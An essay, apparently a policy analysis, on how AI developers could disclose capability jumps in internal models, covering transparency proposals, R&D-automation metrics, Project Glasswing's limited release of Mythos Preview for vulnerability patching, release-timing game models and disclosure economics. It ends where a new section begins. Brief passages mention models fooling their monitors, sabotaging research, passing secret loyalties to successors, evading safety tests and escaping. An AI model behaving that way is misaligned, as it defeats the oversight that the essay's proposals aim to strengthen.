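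Developers would also publish safety cases, including for internal models, with sensitive details redacted. Scientists would read and criticize them, but no regulator would have to approve them. The last measure is protection for whistleblowers who report lawbreaking or extreme risks. It would matter most for new capabilities, because outsiders can hardly tell when a company has failed to disclose one.

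In his later essay for AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo asks for much more. Once a company's models reached certain benchmark scores, it would keep a public leaderboard of its best internal results on every capability of interest. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers heavily monitored access to every model it still used internally, so they could look for flaws and do safety research. It would also let its employees criticise the safety case on social media without clearing their posts first.

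With a leaderboard, nobody has to decide whether an improvement is major. A leaderboard would also show a change of pace as it happened, which disclosing after a constant delay would not. Giving ten thousand researchers access to a model goes well beyond disclosure, and with that many users its abilities would not stay secret for long. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner. He is less confident in these particular policies than in his case against secrecy.

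Anthropic's proposal in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) is much closer to what companies already do. It would apply only to the largest developers, with possible cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Each would publish a framework for managing severe risks, certify that it was following the framework, and publish a system card for each model at deployment. Companies could redact sensitive information, but lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would cover employees who exposed the lie.

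The public would learn from this how a company handles dangerous models in general, but might not learn about its newest one. If deployment means release to customers, as OpenBrain reads it in *AI 2027*, a company could use a far better model for months before it had to give anyone a system card. On that reading, Anthropic would not have had to tell the public anything about Mythos Preview during the six weeks when it was used only internally.

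### What to report about internal models

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) at MATS Research in Berkeley give the most detailed list of what to report, in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* The list covers any model that a company uses to shape its own research or infrastructure, even if customers can also use it, so putting a model on sale would not end the duty to report. They divide the list into four categories and try to answer the objection a company is likely to raise to each.

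| Category | Sample question | What the company may fear | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking? | Rivals learn early of a new model or research strategy | Tell auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay |
| Usage | What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review? | Rivals copy its working methods, or critics attack loose supervision | Publish a summary and give trusted outsiders the details |
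| Safety measures | Has the company tried to make the model fool its monitors? | Attackers learn how to get past the safeguards | Publish a redacted account and send the rest through secure channels |
| Governance | How many employees can use the models, and how senior are they? | The answers expose poor internal controls | Let outsiders review the controls in confidence |

A developer would report whenever its internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. It would also report benchmark scores after each major internal update, again at least every 90 days. Charnock and colleagues prefer regular reports to an extra chapter in the system card, because the card might cover only the internal work that went into one product.

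The 90-day limit would offer little protection in a real jump. If the pace of progress tripled, a developer could stay within the limit and still hide an advance larger than the one from o1 to GPT-5. So a great deal depends on the developer's willingness to call a change significant. Charnock and colleagues discuss requiring a new report when something invalidates the last published safety case, with a longer report for a bigger change. Outsiders could then at least compare the change with an argument they had already read. But they would still rely on the company to notice the problem, and having to report often might tempt it to rush the reports.

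If a company will not answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would first ask how its internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards surround them, which worrying behaviors the company watches for, and how much of the training pipeline experts review. The first answer would reveal a jump in capabilities directly, and a sudden fall in expert review would strongly suggest one.

Confidential reports protect a company from its rivals, but Charnock and colleagues admit that they cannot protect it from a regulator that dislikes their contents. They also admit that outsiders would struggle to verify a report without access to the models.

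### Which numbers would move first?

A regulator trying to catch a jump early would want to know how far AI has taken over AI research, since that could speed up everything else. Public benchmarks are a poor guide to this because, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges, they measure what a model can do, not how much faster its developer is working as a result.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures and assesses how hard each would be to collect and how sensitive it is. Scores on tests of research work, such as reproducing a published result or choosing which idea to try, should change first, because a model can pass these tests before anyone trusts it with real research. Controlled trials could show whether AI systems working alone beat teams of people and AI, which test scores alone cannot. If they began to, that would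 suggest much more automation was possible.

Other measures would move as researchers actually handed over the work. They would spend less of their day writing code and more of it checking what AI had written. The list of actions that AI systems may take without human approval would grow. More of the company's computing power would go to running its own models internally. The capital share might also rise:

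capital share = spending on computing ÷ total spending on AI R&D

If a company's computing bill rises from $4 billion to $9 billion while its other research spending stays at $1 billion, computing's share of research spending rises from 80% to 90%. A larger training run alone would produce the same increase, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading this measure alongside the others.

Some measures would give late or confusing signals. A company's efficiency has doubled if it needs half as much computing power as a year ago to reach the same score, but a year-on-year comparison will be slow to show a change that began last month. Staff numbers could mislead. A company might hire more researchers shortly before full automation, because AI tools had made each of them more valuable.

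Sources disagree on whether even test scores give early warning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) classes them as lagging proxies, whereas Chan and colleagues treat them as leading indicators. Both descriptions seem fair, because a model's score comes after the model exists but before researchers hand their work over to it.

Test scores are the measure companies publish most readily, at least when the scores are good. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect several other measures in confidence, including the split of computing power, the capital share, the use of AI in major decisions, and attempts by AI systems to sabotage research. Governments might then publish industry-wide averages. These protect individual companies but can hide a jump at one of them. If one of five equally large developers raised the share of computing power it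 used for internal AI agents from 20% to 60%, and the others stayed at 20%, the industry average would rise only to 28%.

### What companies report about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some of these numbers. In May 2026 Anthropic promised more detail on how AI tools had sped up its work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A month later it reported the eightfold rise in code output mentioned earlier and said Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, according to Fortune (2026).

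Anthropic called lines of code a poor proxy and said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain. In another of its tests, the next research step AI models proposed was better than the human's 64% of the time. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic had picked the test's 129 moments because the human's choice left room for improvement. Anthropic also did not say how much of its recent progress came from AI-assisted research and how much from more computing power, more data or human ideas. Outsiders would need that breakdown to guess whether progress was about to accelerate.

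The R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in September, is a better measure. It grades work from AL0, where AI is not used, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude worked at that level for 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic plans to publish such figures regularly.

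The index measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. It rose from 1% to 26% in six months, but METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Someone who had only the index could easily expect a much bigger acceleration, or dismiss a real one if the percentage stopped rising.

The supervision figures have gaps too. Anthropic said that a monitor checked more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions. Outsiders cannot tell how many others it should have blocked. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and humans see about 50 of them. Safety work's reported 6% share of the computing power used for AI R&D was measured over a single week in July.

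Companies also decide how to respond to their measurements. According to *Comprehension Audits*, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value at which its measures would trigger limits. METR raised a similar problem with the target in Anthropic's February risk report, objecting that the argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration well before full automation. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available evidence as depending almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

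Outside evaluators can help, but how much depends heavily on their access. A METR researcher who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence recently worked on an assessment of the risks at several AI companies. The team had to explain in advance how each question related to the risk under study, and could not ask anything as open as "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss them. A friend of the researcher compared this to auditing a building's security by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints.

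Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic now plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'. They could then investigate unexpected findings that questionnaires didn't cover.

### Four levels of openness

The METR researcher was writing about Plan A, a far more radical idea that the AI Futures Project published with its AI 2040 scenario. Under Plan A, the US and China would regulate frontier AI together, and each government would see enough of the other's computing to verify the deal without trusting the other side. The plan compares four options for how much everyone else should see.

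| Regime | What people outside would see | Guess at the share of algorithmic secrets that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, experiments and training runs, almost at once | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments approve, with some redactions | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, since researchers and auditors stay inside a sealed site | 14% |
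| Shutdown | Evidence that nobody is doing large-scale AI research | No new secrets to leak |

The AI Futures Project prefers total research transparency. Companies would train their models in special data centres and keep the weights in a database that no human could view directly. People could request most other information and pay to run their own experiments on the latest models. All outgoing data would share a limit of about one megabyte a second to stop anyone smuggling out the weights. A one-terabyte file would take nearly twelve days to leave even if it used the whole allowance, and a public database would keep a copy of it.

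The main reason for so much openness is that it would improve regulation. Without it, a few officials would decide which capabilities and training methods were too dangerous, and the experts with the latest knowledge would mostly work for the companies being regulated. If everybody could read the research, independent scientists could catch bad arguments before officials acted on them. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms if they had to share each discovery immediately. And if outsiders could inspect the training, it would be much harder for a company or government to train a secret loyalty into a model.

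The AI Futures Project accepts that more algorithms would reach covert projects, but it worries more about bad regulation. It calls its leak estimates very rough and would like security experts to improve them. By these estimates, full openness would leak 20 percentage points more than filtering, and even the sealed site would leak 14%. The group also expects strong opposition from leading companies and much of the US executive branch. It concedes that some researchers might avoid safety tests whose results could embarrass their employers.

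This reasoning depends heavily on the deal with China. If both countries limit how fast algorithms can improve, there are fewer new secrets to leak. In an unregulated race, publishing every algorithm would help whoever was behind catch up, and might help a covert project most. The METR researcher likes the idea but thinks it would require coercing some of the world's most powerful companies. Embedded evaluators are the more realistic version.

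### Would disclosure help attackers?

Keeping a model's existence or capabilities secret gives it some protection, as METR conceded in January 2025. Thieves can learn from an announcement which company is worth robbing, and a detailed account of a monitoring system could help somebody get past it. McCandlish's worry about giving rivals a roadmap, in the statement ETV Bharat reproduced, was also partly about safety, because he thought faster rivals would make the risks worse.

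Kokotajlo again replies that China will probably find out anyway, through spying and hacking. He adds that a safety case would not help China build anything faster. He is fairly convincing about powerful governments, but criminals and smaller rivals are much less capable of spying. His reply also rests on a prediction about espionage that the public has no good way to check.

METR thinks developers should not have to announce a dangerous AI capability immediately, just as security researchers do not have to immediately announce a zero-day vulnerability. The developer could first warn the people who can reduce the danger and tell everyone else later. This works best for hacking, where a fairly short list of software makers can repair the flaws, but nobody could write a similar list for a dangerously persuasive model.

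The two sides disagree much less when they discuss particular pieces of information. McCandlish wants to keep the causes of the speed-up secret, and Kokotajlo and Ball would let Anthropic keep its methods secret. But the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The size of a speed-up is a fact about capability, and a regulator would need it to judge how much warning time remained. If Anthropic is right that publishing the details is dangerous, a confidential report to the government would be a reasonable compromise.

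### One jump, four audiences

Suppose that on day 0, a fictional developer called Larch finds in testing that a new model can break into hospital networks without an expert's help. Larch's safety plan counts this as a major capability. Staff start using the model on day 7, and the company releases it on day 120. The table compares three ways of informing people. The middle column combines Kokotajlo and Ball's announcement with the reports that Charnock and colleagues want. It assumes that the government institute takes two days to publish its notice and that Larch delays its public summary by 30 days.

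| Audience | System card on release | Anonymous announcement and regular reports | Public leaderboard and research access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Day 120: test results and safeguards | Day 1: Larch's name and the capability. Day 7: a confidential report on how staff use the model | Day 1: the scores |
| Vetted outsiders | Day 120: test results and safeguards | Day 7: details of the safeguards, in confidence | Day 7: use of the model, under monitoring |
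| The public, including hospitals | Day 120: test results and safeguards | Day 3: an unnamed developer has the capability. Day 37: a summary with Larch's name | Day 1: Larch's name and scores |
| Rival developers | Day 120: test results and safeguards | Day 3: the capability exists, but not whose it is or how it works | Day 1: how far behind Larch they are |

Larch could also decide that the change was not significant. In that case, if it had sent its last regular report 50 days before the tests, it would send the confidential report on day 40 instead of day 7.

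The hospital from the earlier example needs about six months, the last four for installation. If it hears nothing until release, attackers can use the model before the work begins. The anonymous announcement gives the hospital 117 days, but it can use that time only to find money and staff, because the notice does not identify the flaws. The software makers need that information, and none of the options in the three columns reliably provides it to them.

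If Larch sent the makers a list of flaws on day 7, they could finish the fixes by day 37, and the hospital could finish checking them by day 67. The hospital would then have 53 days to install the fixes before the model's release, enough time for a little under half its departments. All the departments would be protected in time only if Larch held the model back until day 187 and no rival released a similar one sooner.

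## How could disclosure spread the benefits of a breakthrough?

A warning alone could not protect the hospital in the Larch example. Disclosure spreads information, but the benefits of a breakthrough also include safer software, new medicines, profits and use of the model itself. People often need access, money or a law to share in those.

| Who could benefit | What information lets them do | What else they need |
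|---|---|---|
| Defenders, such as software makers and hospitals | Find money and staff, and start with the most exposed systems | A list of flaws or a model that finds them, and people to write and install patches |
| Outside researchers | Check published results and build on them | The method, if they want to repeat the work, and the model, if they want to study it |
| Customers, workers and smaller firms | Put off a bad investment, or retrain sooner | An income while they retrain, and access at a price they can pay |
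| Governments | Draft a tax or a sharing scheme before the money arrives | Legal power to collect, and a reliable view of the company's accounts |

### Where information is nearly enough

Disclosure spreads benefits most easily in mathematics. Mathematicians can use the proofs that OpenAI published in October without using the model that wrote them, because a correct proof works the same for everyone. Benefits spread less easily in most other research. If a company announced that its model had designed a promising drug, other laboratories would need the molecule's structure to test the claim, and a patent could still stop them from selling the drug. Researchers who want to know whether a model deceives its users have to run the model.

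Planning also depends mostly on information. Suppose a translation agency is about to sign a five-year lease on a bigger office. If it knew that an AI company already had a model that translates contracts without mistakes, and roughly when the model would go on sale and at what price, it could rent for a year instead. Its translators could also start retraining early if they could afford to, but disclosure wouldn't provide the money.

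Giving a few firms early access can leave others worse off. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were launch partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. Any smaller competitor outside the programme knew what the model could do but had to compete without it.

### Who got into Project Glasswing

Glasswing is the best available test of whether a developer can give defenders time to prepare. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Many partners had been using it for several weeks before the public heard of it on April 7.

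Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they fed into it and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to organisations that help protect open-source software, which anyone can use and modify, much of it maintained by volunteers.

Glasswing partners initially had to keep their findings confidential. Anthropic dropped that condition in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, so companies outside the programme could at least learn from what the partners found.

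For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The code is useless to an attacker, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute it and confirm that the company knew about the flaw in April. A developer could use the same method to record the date of a dangerous test result without revealing the result.

Project Glasswing's first group of members included few organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members on June 2, eight weeks after the launch, many of them from those sectors. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also gained access.

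Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on. It estimated that for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to share scarce access, because one repair can protect many users. But Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, the roughly 200 members were 0.1% of that group.

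### What members found, and how much they fixed

By May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model.

Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software had added 5,500 by October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of these were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reported that the figures came from only 33 organisations, which had released over 9,300 patches. If each patch fixed one flaw, about 7% of the flaws had been patched. Anthropic expects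 the true number of flaws to be at least five times higher.

Open-source projects had more trouble. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they could not keep up. Anthropic said it was early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before details become public, and it expected many more patches soon.

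Few of these benefits seem to have arrived. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, counted 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger on November 2. Since early September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Patrick Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher who has followed Glasswing since April, called the result "a staggering failure".

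The 217 fixes are 0.6% of the findings, but it would be unfair to judge Anthropic by that percentage. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard glossary defines a candidate as any crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it, and many of the 37,966 are probably still unchecked. The ledger also appears to leave out partners' repairs to their own products, and Anthropic may have missed other fixes because maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. Still, 15 recorded fixes in two months is a very poor rate for a programme meant to use a head start.

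Some reports also wasted maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to assess nine. That service leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Across the whole ledger, duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. Garrity had warned that the longer findings wait, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the same flaws. Attackers can also find the flaws that other researchers can find.

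Attackers have apparently done little so far with the software flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck attributes 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic, and it knows of attacks that used two of them. The danger may have been smaller than Anthropic suggested, or the flaws may have been fixed in time, but the count cannot show which.

Security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the figures by June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but there is evidence against this. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. His complaint about the missing details is harder to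 answer, since outsiders still cannot check most of what partners say they found.

### Did the advantage reach anyone outside?

Some of the benefit spread through patches. Anyone who updates Firefox gets Mozilla's repairs without joining Glasswing or even knowing it exists. A hospital benefits in the same way when its suppliers patch their products, although it still has to test and install each patch.

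Companies outside the programme also benefited from public models. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests repairs, used the public Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. That is far faster than the open-source work. Anthropic attributes the difference to these companies fixing their own code, without having to wait for volunteers. For many organisations, having programmers available may matter more than having the best model.

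In August Anthropic began to share Claude Mythos 5's output without giving direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that business customers can have the model scan their code through Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, although credits do not give overworked volunteers more time.

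Access spread only after six months, when Glasswing became part of a larger scheme on October 6. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, and even an independent researcher with a paid account can apply for the lowest, which includes Mythos models for defensive work. Applicants must prove who they are, and Anthropic aims to reply within two days. The highest tier is for testing attacks on systems such as power grids. It allows up to 25 users per organisation, and Anthropic reviews the applications with the US government.

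OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a similar design. Anti-Abuse (2026) describes it as giving defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber, a non-public model for specialised security tasks. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it said it planned to widen access through Daybreak and to relax some cyber safeguards for members. Daybreak shares Glasswing's main limitation, which is that finding flaws faster helps only where somebody has time to repair them.

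### How long a head start do defenders need?

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the release of a model as a game between an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first and can release the model to the other two at once, give it to the defender alone for a fixed number of weeks, or withhold it from both. The defender and the attacker then race over one to three software flaws for up to 48 weeks.

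An attacker has to find a flaw and turn it into a working exploit. A defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine more weeks to install. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also study it to find the flaw it fixes.

Each side attempts one step a week, and a better model makes success more likely. A step that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, the attacker has a 31% chance of finding the flaw in a given week and then a 26% chance of building an exploit:

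attacker's time = 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7 weeks

The defender has the same chance of finding the flaw, then a 31% chance of writing the patch and a 37% chance of completing the tests. Shipping takes one week:

defender's time = 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10 weeks

The same sums with the paper's estimates for older models show why a head start might have become more important.

| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Weeks to an exploit | Weeks to a shipped patch |
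|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |
| Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 |

The defender ships first on average when both sides use GPT-4o, but the attacker is ready three weeks earlier when both use Mythos Preview. Giving Mythos Preview only to the defender puts the defender ahead again for as long as the head start lasts.

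In the full game, when both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become about a quarter more frequent and the defender is hardly better off. Releasing Mythos Preview to the defender first makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than releasing it to everyone at once. The best head start is 12 weeks if there is one flaw and 24 weeks if there are two. Withholding the model from both sides gives the defender no lead.

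These durations depend on guesses. Landolt and colleagues had no measured weekly success rates, so they asked GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and estimate them from benchmark results. They also had to choose how much each week of delay costs the lab, and a higher cost shortens the best head start. When they varied the success rates within the panel's uncertainty, an early release to the defender was still best in 80% to 95% of simulations. The results therefore support giving the defender some head start much more strongly than they support the 168-day figure.

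Anthropic's actual head start was about two months if it ended with the public release of Claude Fable 5 in June. But Fable 5 blocks cyber work that could be used for attack as well as defence, so attackers may not have gained the full capability then.

The game's results depend most on how quickly the defender writes and tests patches, which fits what happened in Glasswing. But the game has only one defender, who always gets the model and never faces more than three flaws. Real maintainers had thousands of reports to work through, and most organisations had no access to the model. The game also leaves out rival labs, which might release a similar model during the head start. A longer delay would help open-source projects only if they could use it to catch up.

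### The case against delaying public release

The game also ignores what the lab does with the model in the meantime. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* is mostly about the risk that a company will withhold a model from the public while using it to build a more capable one.

Like METR, the essay argues that safety checks at public release come too late for the most dangerous models. An internal model that does the research to create its successor can shape the successor's goals, and could pass on a flaw or a secret loyalty to a few people. The successor might then behave well in every safety test, or outmanoeuvre the people trying to block its release. It might also escape, or be so useful that competitors and governments push for release anyway.

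Meanwhile, the delay concentrates power, because the company's staff and a few officials have a capability that nobody else can use. Outside researchers also have only weaker models to study and to use in their safety work. The essay recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. For models close to automating AI research, it favors public release before companies use them for that research.

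The strongest immediate reason to delay a public release is misuse, since a public model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The author accepts that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably make people safer for a while. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because a public model also shows people the danger and lets more of them prepare. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than hacking, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hampering defenders much.

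A company could try to keep defenders permanently ahead by never giving the public the best model. The author takes this idea seriously but thinks it would be expensive and require unusual discipline. If the company ever gave up the policy, the public would face a large jump in capabilities all at once.

Rivals could also benefit from public release, by using the model for their own AI research or by training a cheaper model on its answers (distillation). The essay calls this "plausibly the biggest downside" because it would speed up AI development everywhere and shrink the leader's lead. Blocking requests for advanced AI research might reduce the problem. The author guesses that the benefits of release are still larger.

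Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, described much of this trade-off in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought greater openness would mostly be good in the short term, but that openness about source code and scientific methods could later make the race so close that a company could not win if it took any precaution that slowed it down. He was more favourable to openness about safety methods and a system's goals, and less sure about openness on capabilities. A developer could follow much of his analysis by publishing its safety methods while keeping its training recipe private.

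Bostrom's worry is a reason to hesitate over public release, but publishing a model's test results would help rivals much less than letting them use the model. The essay's author is also very uncertain about the proposal ("could easily change my mind") and concedes that delaying public release might be a useful first step towards delaying internal use. The author thought Mythos Preview posed little risk of global catastrophe and favoured releasing it soon after training. But in May Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, and the slow patching suggests that many systems would still have been unpatched if the model had been released earlier. The essay is more convincing about a future model that can do most AI research by itself, because delaying only its public release would leave the main danger inside the company.

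### Sharing the money

Public release would not distribute the profits either. A government could tax them, and early warning would give it time to draft the law. But a finance ministry could know that a model is extraordinary without knowing how much its owner will earn, or in which country. A company might also report little profit for years because it was spending its revenue on computing.

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a voluntary alternative called the Windfall Clause, in which an AI company promises to give a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. Such profits are unlikely for any one company, so the promise costs little when the company makes it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found that the promise might also make the AI race safer.

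They use a simple model in which taking precautions slows a company down. When the companies know how far ahead the leader is, the chance that the leader avoids a disaster is

safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Enmity measures how much a company minds losing to a rival. At 0, the company considers a rival's victory as good as its own, and at 1 it considers that victory as bad as the disaster. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, safety is 25%.

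Suppose every company promises half the prize to causes it likes fairly well, so that it minds the donation only 20% as much as a disaster. Losing now hurts less, because half the prize goes to those causes whoever wins. The effective enmity falls to

0.8 × (1 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.44

Safety rises to 0.2 ÷ 0.44, or about 45%. The leader's expected payoff also rises, from 0.25 to about 0.41, because its chance of avoiding a disaster nearly doubles and it still values the shared prize at 90% of the full one. A promise of roughly 79% would bring safety to its maximum in this example.

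Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed it, so that nobody gives up an advantage alone. They also find that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning how far ahead or behind they were. In their model, however, they assume that the winner keeps its word and that everyone expects it to.

Before relying on such a promise, outsiders would need to know who all the serious competitors are, since a secret project could stay out of the agreement. They would also need to know whether profits had passed the agreed level. Audited accounts would show this, but perhaps only after the company had used its model internally for months to gain an enormous advantage. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a company with such a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal case against it. Regular checks on a company's internal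 models would let a court or government act earlier, while it could still enforce the promise.

The improvement in safety also depends on those checks. A company that does not trust its rivals to pay has as much reason to mind losing as before, so its effective enmity stays at 0.8. If that company leads the race, safety stays at 25%.

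## Why would a firm keep a breakthrough to itself?

The benefits of a breakthrough are hard to share if its owner never admits to having one. Economists have an argument that the owner usually would admit it, even if no law required it. If disclosure is free and buyers can check it, buyers treat silence as bad news, so nearly every firm discloses. Economists call this result unraveling.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet or be vague but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty.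 The seller therefore does best by printing the true number, even if nobody else sells apples.

Suppose five AI companies each have an unreleased model, and investors would value the models at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 if they could see them. If every company keeps quiet, investors value each model at the average, 50. The companies with the 70 and the 90 would get a higher valuation by publishing their test results, so they do. The remaining three models average 30, so the company with the 50 publishes. The last two average 20, so the company with the 30 publishes too. Only the company with the worst model is still silent, and investors value that model at 10 anyway.

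Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who knows several facts about a product. Buyers assume that any fact he withholds is very unfavourable, so he discloses everything he knows.

The argument assumes that disclosure costs the company nothing, that buyers know the company has something to disclose, and that they can check what it tells them. Any of these assumptions can fail for an unreleased AI model.

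### When disclosure helps a rival

Proprietary cost is what a firm loses when a rival learns from its disclosures. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows. In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that even a fixed cost of disclosure stops the unraveling partway.

Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and disclosure costs *c*. A firm of quality *x* that discloses ends up with *x* − *c*. A silent firm gets the average quality of all the silent firms. If every firm below some threshold *T* is silent, that average is *T*/2, and a firm exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

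*T* − *c* = *T*/2

*T* = 2*c*

With a disclosure cost of 0.2, the lowest 40% of firms stay silent and investors value each of them at 0.2. A firm of quality 0.4 would be left with 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it disclosed, the same as if it stayed silent. At a cost of 0.5, even the best firm would be left with 0.5, the average for all firms, so no firm gains by disclosing. *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) gives the same thresholds.

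Investors can still guess that a silent firm is below average, but they can no longer tell whether its model is nearly worthless or fairly good.

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains that disclosure also leaves firms worse off as a group. Investors guess correctly on average, so whatever value the better firms gain from disclosure, the others lose, and the firms that disclose still bear the cost of doing so. If 60% of firms each pay 0.2 to disclose, the average firm is 0.12 worse off than if nobody ever disclosed. Firms would therefore prefer to commit in advance to staying silent. The rest of society may well prefer disclosure, because a rival that learns something useful gains from it, and so might a hospital that gets a warning.

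### When nobody knows there is anything to tell

Managers also withhold some information that would be no use to a rival. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) gives reasons for this, the better-known being that investors may not know whether a manager has learned anything. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one who has no news.

Suppose quality is still spread evenly from 0 to 1, disclosure is free, and a company has a one in four chance of having no results yet. In equilibrium, companies with results below 1/3 stay silent. Half of the silent companies have no results, and their models are worth 0.5 on average. The other half are hiding results that average 1/6. Investors therefore value a silent company at 1/3, so a company with a result of 1/3 gains nothing by disclosing it.

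If the chance that a company has no results falls from 25% to 1%, the disclosure threshold falls from 1/3 to 1/11, and almost every company with results discloses them. Dye found a similar effect in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*. Firms withhold less when investors are more likely to find out for themselves whether a firm has information.

Outsiders cannot predict when an AI company will finish a training run, so its silence is hard to interpret. A company that says nothing about automated hacking may have a model that is alarmingly good at it, or may not have finished the tests. METR's report on Anthropic probably made silence harder simply by listing unreleased models, because people could then ask about each one. A developer could make its own silence harder to keep by announcing when a training run ends, without giving any results. This would hurt the company far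 less than publishing the results, although rivals would still learn something about its schedule.

A company can also stay ignorant on purpose. If a bad safety result would be embarrassing and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone ran the test, the company's easiest way to avoid having one to hide is to skip the test.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

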